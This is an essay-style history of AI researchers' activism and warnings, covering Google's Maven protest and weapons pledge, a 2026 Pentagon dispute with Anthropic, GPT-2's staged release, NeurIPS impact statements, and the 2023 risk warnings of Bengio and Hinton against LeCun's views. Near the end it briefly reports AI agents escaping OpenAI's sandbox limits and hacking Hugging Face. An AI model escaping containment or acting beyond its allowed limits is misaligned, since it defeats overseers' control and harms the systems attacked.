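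Google gave way on 1 June, when Greene told staff that the company would let the contract expire in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later the company published its AI principles, which ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to do so. They also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

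The employees did not get everything they asked for. Google completed the existing contract and said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. An image-recognition tool that helps an analyst choose a target might not count as a weapon under the "principal purpose" wording, which could still allow a project much like Maven. Google also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach", a phrase its managers later used.

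Greene wrote that the company had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract, so the protest may not have been the only reason Google adopted them. The end of the contract is much harder to explain without the protest, because Google had been defending the work only weeks earlier and nothing else in the public record explains the change. But Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

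### Why the employees had bargaining power

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the fullest early account of why a few thousand signatures could influence one of the world's largest companies. He argued that, as a community of experts, AI researchers had recognised authority on a new and confusing subject, access to decision-makers and a fairly united view. As employees, they could also harm a company that refused to listen. He opened by quoting Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

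Belfield took five conditions for successful bargaining from research on trade unions and applied them to AI. Google sold to consumers, so it was more exposed to bad publicity than a defence contractor such as Palantir. It could not easily replace AI specialists or carry on with a skeleton staff. Demand for specialists exceeded supply, and newcomers with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. They were also unusually willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Of the five conditions, only the structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

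Researchers could sometimes put pressure on an institution without working for it. In April 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The threat was credible because universities depend on outside collaborators, and KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

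Belfield was cautious about the future because universities were training more AI specialists, who might be easier to replace and might not share the outlook of people who had all attended the same small conferences. Some of the organisers also had doubts. Later in 2018, Google employees who opposed a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and wanted safeguards that did not depend on another petition.

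### The end of Google's weapons pledge

Google removed the list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson, when asked about the change, pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises. In that post, *Responsible AI*, Google argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. Google said it would judge each piece of work by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

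Google weighed benefits against risks in both 2018 and 2025, but in 2018 it also banned work on weapons, whatever the benefits. After it dropped the ban in 2025, employees could no longer argue that a weapons project broke a rule, only that managers had weighed the benefits wrongly.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful" purposes. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons. In response, the administration cancelled the company's government contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies.

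Employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI took its side in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their companies to stand together in refusing the same two uses. The letter had about 450 signatures when Engadget reported on it in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and eventually had nearly 900. In March more than 30 employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit.

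A third appeal, in April, went to Google alone. More than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice-presidents, asked Pichai to reject classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google had proposed contract terms that would rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. The organisers thought these terms useless because no outsider can see what happens on a classified network. They justified speaking out by their position, writing that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter*, 2026).

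Google signed anyway, and news of the deal came out on the same day as the letter. The contract has wording against both uses, but Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that experts think it does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

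Several people left, but their departures did not change the contract. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Android, resigned in June and said that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who had quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. Her colleague Andreas Kirsch had both worries. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for military AI and for building superintelligence safely, according to a Chinese summary (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

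### Does Belfield's account still hold?

Several factors help explain why the employees lost. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened technology workers and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google had also learned from 2018, and closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which employees had used to organise. One DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal because the company never announced it. Liguori said that, in principle, she was not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life, the kind of restriction Belfield meant when he wrote about non-disclosure agreements.

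Consumer pressure still had some effect. After OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon, customers boycotted ChatGPT, staff objected, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google signed later, after OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, and attracted less attention.

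Fewer researchers now have the leverage of being hard to replace. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who tried for months to stop the deal, thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but might listen to a few people it could not replace. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes collecting about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment of it.

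Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean could have stopped the deal but did not threaten to leave over it. Turner says he suggested over lunch that Dean head the review body and that Dean did not take up the idea, but he gives no other details of the conversation. Dean had left Google by early August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. Turner's theory that a single star researcher could have changed the decision therefore remains untested. The larger group's failure is clearer, since about 1,000 people had signed the April letter by early May without winning any visible concession.

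Turner also asked for help from outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, he urged Stuart Russell to speak up for Anthropic and against unrestricted military contracts. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage, but Turner says that the association Russell chairs dropped a promised poll of its members and never made a statement. Yoshua Bengio's office also declined to make a statement. Turner is a disappointed campaigner giving his own side, and the others may have had reasons he didn't know about. Still, Russell and Bengio had both signed a call for international red lines on autonomous weapons five months earlier, which was easier than opposing a particular government in a specific dispute.

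Belfield gives too little weight to what a government can do to a company that refuses. In his view, employees, managers and the government all had to agree before American AI companies would work widely on autonomous weapons. In 2018 Google could let a contract lapse at the cost of some revenue. By April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon try to cut a competitor off from military contractors. A judge later called the attempt "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but managers negotiating in the spring could not count on such a ruling.

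The 2018 protest still hurt Google's standing with the Pentagon eight years later, even though employees could no longer make the company refuse military work. Turner quotes a March 2026 *New York Times* report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief signed by Dean and others added to their doubts.

### Two proposals for the field

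Most AI researchers in 2018 had no military contract to protest against. Two computer scientists had suggestions for them, one of whom was Ed Felten, a Princeton professor who had advised President Obama. In December he spoke in Montreal at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning. According to Axios' *AI makers get political*, he told the audience that they had been hiding in their basements and in effect playing God by deciding which technology to release to the public. He wanted them to stop assuming they knew what was best for people and to get into the room where politicians make decisions. He also presented a mathematical model of democracy to explain why political decisions can look senseless to an outsider.

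Felten thought it "only fair" that the people whose lives AI would change should have a say in how that happened, and he was not asking researchers to take charge. His view conflicts with that of the pure scientist, who leaves politics alone, and that of the self-governing professional, who settles the rules among colleagues.

Brent Hecht chaired the Future of Computing Academy, a group of young professionals within the Association for Computing Machinery. In March 2018 he and his colleagues published *It's Time to Do Something*, which pointed out that computer scientists routinely described the benefits of their work and left out the harms. They proposed that peer reviewers require every paper and grant application to discuss reasonably foreseeable negative effects as well as positive ones. Researchers who found serious harms would also suggest technologies or policies to reduce them.

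Reviewers would reject a paper for failing to discuss its effects, but not normally because those effects were bad. Hecht's group chose peer review because it already existed and because researchers need publications to build a career. Reviewers therefore had a power that petitioners lack, since it does not depend on the author's employer or on press attention. But a reviewer who can check a proof may know nothing about labour markets or policing. Many harms also come from combining several papers that each look harmless, so no single author could foresee them.

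### GPT-2

OpenAI ran the best-known experiment in withholding research. Its language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training, and learned to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in fluent English, though it often contradicted itself. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but did not publish the full model, the training data or the training code.

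OpenAI said that people might use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It also expected later systems to be more dangerous, and wanted the field to practise making decisions about publication before much depended on them. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

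It released the model in four sizes over nine months:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave outside researchers access to larger versions. It wanted to see how the risk grew with size while it could still halt further releases.

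Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked for the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Others complained that journalists had tried the full model before most researchers could, which made the caution look like marketing. A more practical objection was that withholding the model would hurt university laboratories most. A government running a propaganda campaign could afford to train its own, but a graduate student who wanted to study the model's biases or build a tool to detect its output probably could not.

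Other researchers soon tested whether OpenAI could hold the model back. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had tried to reproduce GPT-2 and would publish the result. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, partly because he thought it would set a bad precedent. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that anyone with the money could do the same. Like Joliot-Curie in 1939, they published work that others wanted to withhold, but the physicists of his time had needed a specialised laboratory.

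Some groups followed OpenAI's example. By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and most of them had not published a full-sized model. The company Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also adopted staged releases.

The outside research gave mixed results. In a Cornell study, readers gave the largest model's news stories an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, which is too low to rely on when people wrote most of the text being checked. In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

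That is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, although critics could take it as proof that there was none. Someone who used GPT-2 for spam had no reason to announce it, and the most capable version had been public for only a few months, in a copy that most people had never heard of. The experiment showed more about procedure: a company could delay its own release and study the effects without giving up much, but the delay lasted only until someone who disagreed spent $50,000 to build and release a copy.

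In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 private and sold access through an interface it controlled, which let it cut off abusive users and also earn money. After that, a company that kept its best model private could cite safety while profiting from the decision, and outsiders had trouble telling which mattered more. Felten's complaint about researchers who decide on the public's behalf applied to both models, because OpenAI made the choice itself each time.

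### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS tried something close to Hecht's proposal. The organisers told all authors to include a statement of the broader impact of their work, covering its ethical aspects and its future effects on society, both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Researchers submitting theoretical papers could say that they foresaw no effects. There was little other official guidance, and research from the time found that authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed and wanted examples.

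In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read a sample of 300 statements. They recorded whether authors described consequences as good or bad, how specific and certain the descriptions were, and what the authors recommended. The subjects included privacy, jobs and the environment, but also ordinary technical goals such as efficiency and robustness, so an author could present a faster program as an effect on society.

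*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898 statements and compares them by subject, country and type of institution. It concludes that a requirement of this kind needs better incentives, clearer expectations and more open discussion of the results. The incentives were the hardest to fix. Researchers gained nothing from a thorough account of how someone might misuse their work, and it might draw a reviewer's attention to a problem, so a bland paragraph was safer. Researchers also usually wrote the statement after finishing the research, when it was too late to choose a different project.

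In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist. One question was whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. They could answer yes, no or not applicable, and an honest "no" was not in itself grounds for rejection. The checklist was easier to complete and encouraged authors to discuss impact in the paper itself, but it also let more of them say very little.

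The checklist's formal requirements later became stricter. By 2025 the conference rejected papers without one and published the answers with each accepted paper. One question asked about positive and negative effects, and another asked about safeguards for any data or model with a high risk of misuse. Authors who answered "no" or "not applicable" to the question about effects had to explain why. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics specialists. This process is much weaker than the pre-publication review that many researchers told Zhang and colleagues they favoured, because authors have often posted a paper online by the time a conference receives it.

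### What made a limit last

Only the weakest of the rules that Google, OpenAI and NeurIPS adopted is still in force. NeurIPS still makes authors answer a question about harm because the requirement takes the organisers little effort and applies to everyone who wants to publish there. No company loses a contract over it. Google's weapons pledge meant giving up revenue, and it lasted less than seven years. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 lasted nine months, and outsiders had got round it by the sixth month.

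The Maven protesters won partly because AI talent was scarce, but they did not use that advantage to secure lasting limits. Managers made them a promise that no contract or outside body enforced, and later withdrew it. Publicity also put only temporary pressure on companies. It worked in 2018, when Google was the company in the news, and to some extent against OpenAI in 2026, but Google then signed a similar contract with much less trouble.

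Anthropic kept its limits on military use under heavier pressure than Google faced in 2018 because its management agreed with them and was prepared to go to court. Management's support protects such limits better than a petition does, as long as the same people are in charge. Google's managers can still refuse military work too, and Turner reports that in 2026 the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. But reviewers can only reject uses they know about, and the classified contract does not require the Pentagon to tell Google how it uses the models.

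## Why did some leading researchers begin to warn the public in 2023?

The Google employees who protested in 2018 and the researchers who argued over GPT-2 worried mostly about what people would do with AI. In the spring of 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warned the public that people might also lose control of the technology. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, had seen the same systems but disagreed with them.

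### Bengio's account

In May 2023 a BBC headline described Bengio as feeling "lost" over his life's work. Bengio denied saying so, and wrote his own account of how he had changed his mind. For most of his career he had been testing the idea that a few simple principles, comparable to the laws of physics, might explain intelligence. He gave no thought to misuse because his systems were so far from human ability and the work was academic, an attitude he now calls "wrong and short-sighted".

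After companies adopted deep learning, Yoshua Bengio began to discuss ethical and legal limits on AI with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities. Those discussions led to the Montreal Declaration of 2017–18, and he was doing related work with UNESCO in 2023. He was therefore already involved in policy, but he had never considered that some knowledge might be dangerous or that researchers should keep some code to themselves. In 2023 he began to doubt whether his field should keep making AI more capable at the same speed, a concern that went well beyond the rules on discrimination and weapons he already favoured.

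He had met the argument for such doubts four years earlier, in a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. He understood the danger of a machine whose behaviour departs from what people intend, but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally". He still believed two of the usual reasons for keeping a distance, that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that nobody could design safeguards for a machine so unlike the existing ones. He was glad that other people studied safety, and continued his own work on giving neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2 abilities.

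When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little in the design and mainly used more computing power and data. He had also spent over two years on a training method that might close the remaining gap, and he began to see that this might not take long. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90 per cent confidence. This was a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

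He then signed the open letter asking for a pause. His explanation discusses misuse at greater length than loss of control. Language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and someone with little skill or money could adapt a harmless one for a malicious purpose. The program AutoGPT had also shown how easily a chatbot could be turned into an agent that acts on the internet. He started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

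Two years later, Bengio put more emphasis on his family. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said he had known the arguments but had not taken them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He said "love, not fear" had made him change course. His 2023 essay also mentions the grandchild, but there the new estimate comes first, and thinking about his family makes it impossible to ignore. The two accounts are compatible, though they show how hard it is, even for him, to say which cause came first.

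### Hinton's alarm

Hinton had spent fifty years building computer models that learn a little like the brain does. According to *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023), he had realised only "very recently" that the big models were "actually much better than the brain".

Hinton's reason is that computers can share what they learn faster than people can. People pass on knowledge in words, and Bengio, retelling a lecture that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023, puts the rate of speech at 39 bits per second. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, which computers can copy exactly. A company can therefore run many identical copies of a network, let each learn from different data, and combine the changes so that every copy gains what any of them learned.

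GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, come to 24 billion bits. Reading them aloud at 39 bits per second would take about nineteen and a half years, while a one-gigabit connection could carry them in 24 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because one sentence can convey a lot to a listener who already knows the background, but the gap is so large that the argument would hold even after a large correction. Hinton concludes that machines working on merely human principles would soon become superhuman, because they could share what they learn.

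That argument is about ability and does not show that such machines would do harm. To argue that they might, Hinton relied on a point he had made in 2015, that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He then expected AI no sooner than 2070. By 2023 he thought it might be close, and he had a new reason to expect it to surpass people once it came.

Hinton announced in early May that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and had joined the company in 2013, when it paid $44 million for a firm he had started with two students. He thought Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but he pointed out that it was legally obliged to serve its shareholders and not everyone else.

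Soon Hinton was getting requests to talk every two minutes, by his own count, but he had little to recommend. He wished he could offer something as simple as telling people to stop burning carbon. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he spoke of "huge uncertainty" and said "I'm just sounding the alarm". His one piece of practical advice was for young researchers to compare how many people were improving AI with how many were trying to keep it under control.

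He had political views, though he had no policy for this danger. He called himself a socialist, objected to private ownership of "the means of computation", and said he tended to disagree with the American government about national security. He kept these opinions apart from the warning, which made it harder for people who disliked his politics to dismiss it. But this also left others to decide on the remedy, including the executives of AI companies, who met White House officials about safety that same week.

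### The pause letter

By then, the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

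The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) also proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general. They asked for new regulators, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and official tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power.

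The institute's 2015 letter had called only for research. Its 2023 letter called for a halt and new laws, and said that decisions about propaganda, jobs and the control of civilisation should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". It still left the safety protocols for laboratories and experts to write. Biologists had written their own safety rules at Asilomar, an example the letter's organisers cited.

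More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI helped create a popular image generator. Russell signed, as did Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2009. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. The total later passed 31,000.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, and the other signatories first saw it when asked to sign. The organisers also admitted that someone had maliciously added false names after the letter leaked, and that some real signatories had hedged their support. The 31,000 signatures are weak evidence of expert opinion because anyone could sign. The roughly 1,500 professors who had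 signed by the end of March are better evidence that the concern had spread through universities, though the organisers did not say how many of them worked on AI.

Critics complained that the letter added to the hype about AI by treating a chatbot as a step towards human-level machines. The organisers replied that they might be wrong about such machines, but the consequences would be profound if they were right.

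Other critics thought the letter distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. One was Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, who co-wrote a paper cited in the letter's first footnote. The institute answered that nobody had to choose between the two concerns, and that it had supported European legislation on present harms. Two of the letter's four opening questions were indeed about propaganda and jobs. But the critics were right about the remedy, because a limit on systems stronger than GPT-4 would have left every existing product on the market, as the organisers confirmed.

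The pause letter's supporters had more trouble with practical objections. They suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the computing power used in training, a measure regulators could use, but the letter set no threshold. They said six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They also conceded that it was too short to complete the reforms they wanted, so the pause alone could not have achieved what they hoped. They expected it to help build political will, but no major laboratory paused.

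### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word sentence. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger to "pandemics and nuclear war". They did not ask for a pause or a law, or say how AI might cause extinction, how likely that was, or when it might happen.

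David Krueger, then at Cambridge University, had suggested a single sentence instead of another long letter so that more people could agree. The approach worked, and the signatories included Hinton and Bengio as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies would have had to stop work under the March letter. Eric Horvitz also signed, though fourteen years earlier members of the panel he appointed had proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had signed.

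Like the Asilomar principles, the statement attracted wide support partly because it required so little of those who signed it. An executive could sign it and still train larger models. Gebru objected that some of the people warning about AI had invested billions in building it. Other critics suspected an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who called the statement a "wall of shame".

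Dan Hendrycks, who ran the centre, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global*. He agreed that governments must deal with harms people already felt, and argued that societies can manage several risks at once. Bengio faced the same complaint, and in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* he recalls people asking him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would use up the public's attention. He replied that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet in case they distract from child labour.

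His analogy shows that the request was odd, but not that attention is unlimited. Neither side offered data on whether talk of extinction crowded out talk of discrimination. The suspicion about motives applies better to executives, who might gain from rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, than to Russell and Bengio, who were professors, or Hinton, who had just given up a job.

### LeCun and the same evidence

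LeCun is as qualified as they are, and he had ample opportunity to hear their case. Bengio calls him a friend and says they have debated many times. They disagree mainly about what it means that a machine can use language well.

LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He left Meta to build what he calls world models, systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, at a start-up, AMI Labs. In a talk summarised in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), he argued that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. Someone who believes this has little reason to shorten a forecast because a chatbot writes fluently.

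In Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun argued against slowing AI development. 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current systems were not clever enough to control humanity. He said progress would come gradually in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers would appear overnight. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

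LeCun's comparison with jets can also support the case for regulation. Aviation is safe partly because public authorities certify aircraft before anyone may sell them, and many of the people he argues against want something similar for AI.

He also conceded that mathematics and software development are exceptions to his claim that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already gathered. This concession matters more than he suggested, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. Bengio had argued in 2024 that a machine would not need every human ability to be dangerous. If it matched the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies to design its successors, and progress might then speed up a great deal within months. LeCun's exceptions cover much of the ability this would require. His case therefore depends mostly on his belief that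 progress will stay gradual, which is a forecast as uncertain as Bengio's.

### Where the three stood in late 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That autumn, Hinton and LeCun disagreed about how worrying rogue agents were.

Hinton said that people had dismissed rogue agents as science fiction a few years earlier, "and it's all happened". LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the fault lay with "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. Both descriptions can be true, but Russell had been warning for years about machines that do exactly what people asked while pursuing a badly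 specified goal, so LeCun's explanation is less reassuring than he intended.

On 13 October, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing a letter about models capable of hacking. They wanted a new international organisation to decide how securely developers must contain such models, and to keep a record of the times when containment failed. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) also describes Hinton's quarrel with Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia. Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent risk of human extinction from AI within a few decades. Huang said the figure was not based on science and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

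The answer gives sound advice on how to act on a risk, but it does not explain where the 10 per cent comes from. Huang was right that no experiment or past record supports the number, but none supports a low number either.

In November, Hinton warned of a large incident "this year or next", such as a temporary failure of financial or power systems, according to Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*. He added that humanity might have been better off never developing AI. Later that month he told Channel 4 News that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating people. Three and a half years earlier he had been "just sounding the alarm", but Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him firmly among those who want to slow development. He was glad that Anthropic talks about the dangers, but doubted that fear of China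 getting there first was a good reason to carry on.

Bengio's position had changed less since 2023, but he was doing more technical work. He chaired an international scientific report on AI safety for governments, and had proposed Scientist AI, a kind of AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. He wanted developers to use it to check the actions of less trustworthy agents, but was not sure that anyone could build it.

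LeCun was campaigning as hard as either of them. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June he had attacked the American government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and compared the move to banning the printing press. On 22 November he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of AI since GPT-2 to get governments to outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism", as quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models.

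Some evidence supports LeCun on GPT-2. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) points out that readers in the Cornell study rated the full model's text only 0.19 points more credible, on a 10-point scale, than the next smaller version's, so OpenAI had little to gain by holding back the last release. This shows that the caution was excessive for that model, but it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, and it is weak evidence about far more capable models released seven years later.

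None of the three now thinks scientists should leave policy to others. They disagree about how dangerous the technology is, so they disagree about whether to ask governments to act or to hold back.

### What explains the change?

The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT surprised them. Bengio wrote in 2024 that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected to wait decades for a system as capable. Surprise also fits the timing well, since both he and Hinton spoke out within about six months of ChatGPT's release. But the chatbot changed the minds of researchers who thought language and reasoning were the hard part of AI, and not that of LeCun, who thought the hard part was understanding the physical world.

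Shorter forecasts explain why the two men felt they had to act at once. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up. If a treaty takes fifteen years, governments have time to wait when human-level AI is fifty years away, but they are already late if it may be only five years away. A short forecast is not essential for raising the alarm, though, since Russell was warning people in 2016, when he still expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years.

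Bengio himself stresses a psychological explanation, that researchers like to believe their work does good and so favor reassuring arguments and avoid frightening ones. This plausibly explains why he could read Russell's book in 2019 and carry on as before. It does not explain why those arguments stopped reassuring him in 2023, unless the evidence had become too strong to dismiss. It also doesn't help much in deciding who is right, because both sides have interests at stake. LeCun chairs a company that will do better if language models disappoint, and Bengio has a research plan that matters most if AI agents are dangerous. Bengio asks people on both sides, including himself, to look for such biases in themselves.

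By his own account, leaving Google mattered to Hinton, but it mainly affected when and how he spoke. He had already told Khatchadourian about his doubts about control while still working there. Bengio, as a professor, had always been free to speak. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement while running AI companies. LeCun has since left Meta and is no more worried than before.

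The last explanation is that some researchers may have been worried for years but stayed quiet until they could speak alongside others. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, evidently thought so. The introduction to its *Statement on AI Risk* says that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. A researcher who believes that half of her colleagues are worried may still expect to look foolish for speaking up if she thinks they don't know this about each other.

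Suppose five researchers are equally worried, but each will sign a statement only after a certain number of others have signed.

| Researcher | Others who must sign first | Signs? | After one change | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes | 2 | No |
| C | 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| D | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| E | 4 | Yes | 4 | No |

In the first case A signs, which is enough for B, and then C, D and E follow. In the second case B is slightly more cautious and waits for two names. Everyone except A now needs to see at least two, so A signs alone. The average number of names required has risen only from 2 to 2.2, and nobody's opinion about AI has changed. Yet a journalist would see a united profession in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured such thresholds among AI researchers.

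If something like this happened in 2023, the thousand names on the March letter made it easier for people to sign the May statement, and the concern researchers expressed in public grew more than their private beliefs changed. This probably helps explain why so many people signed more than why the researchers at the top of the list did. Bengio advised on the March letter before anyone had signed it, and Hinton had gone public some weeks before the May statement.

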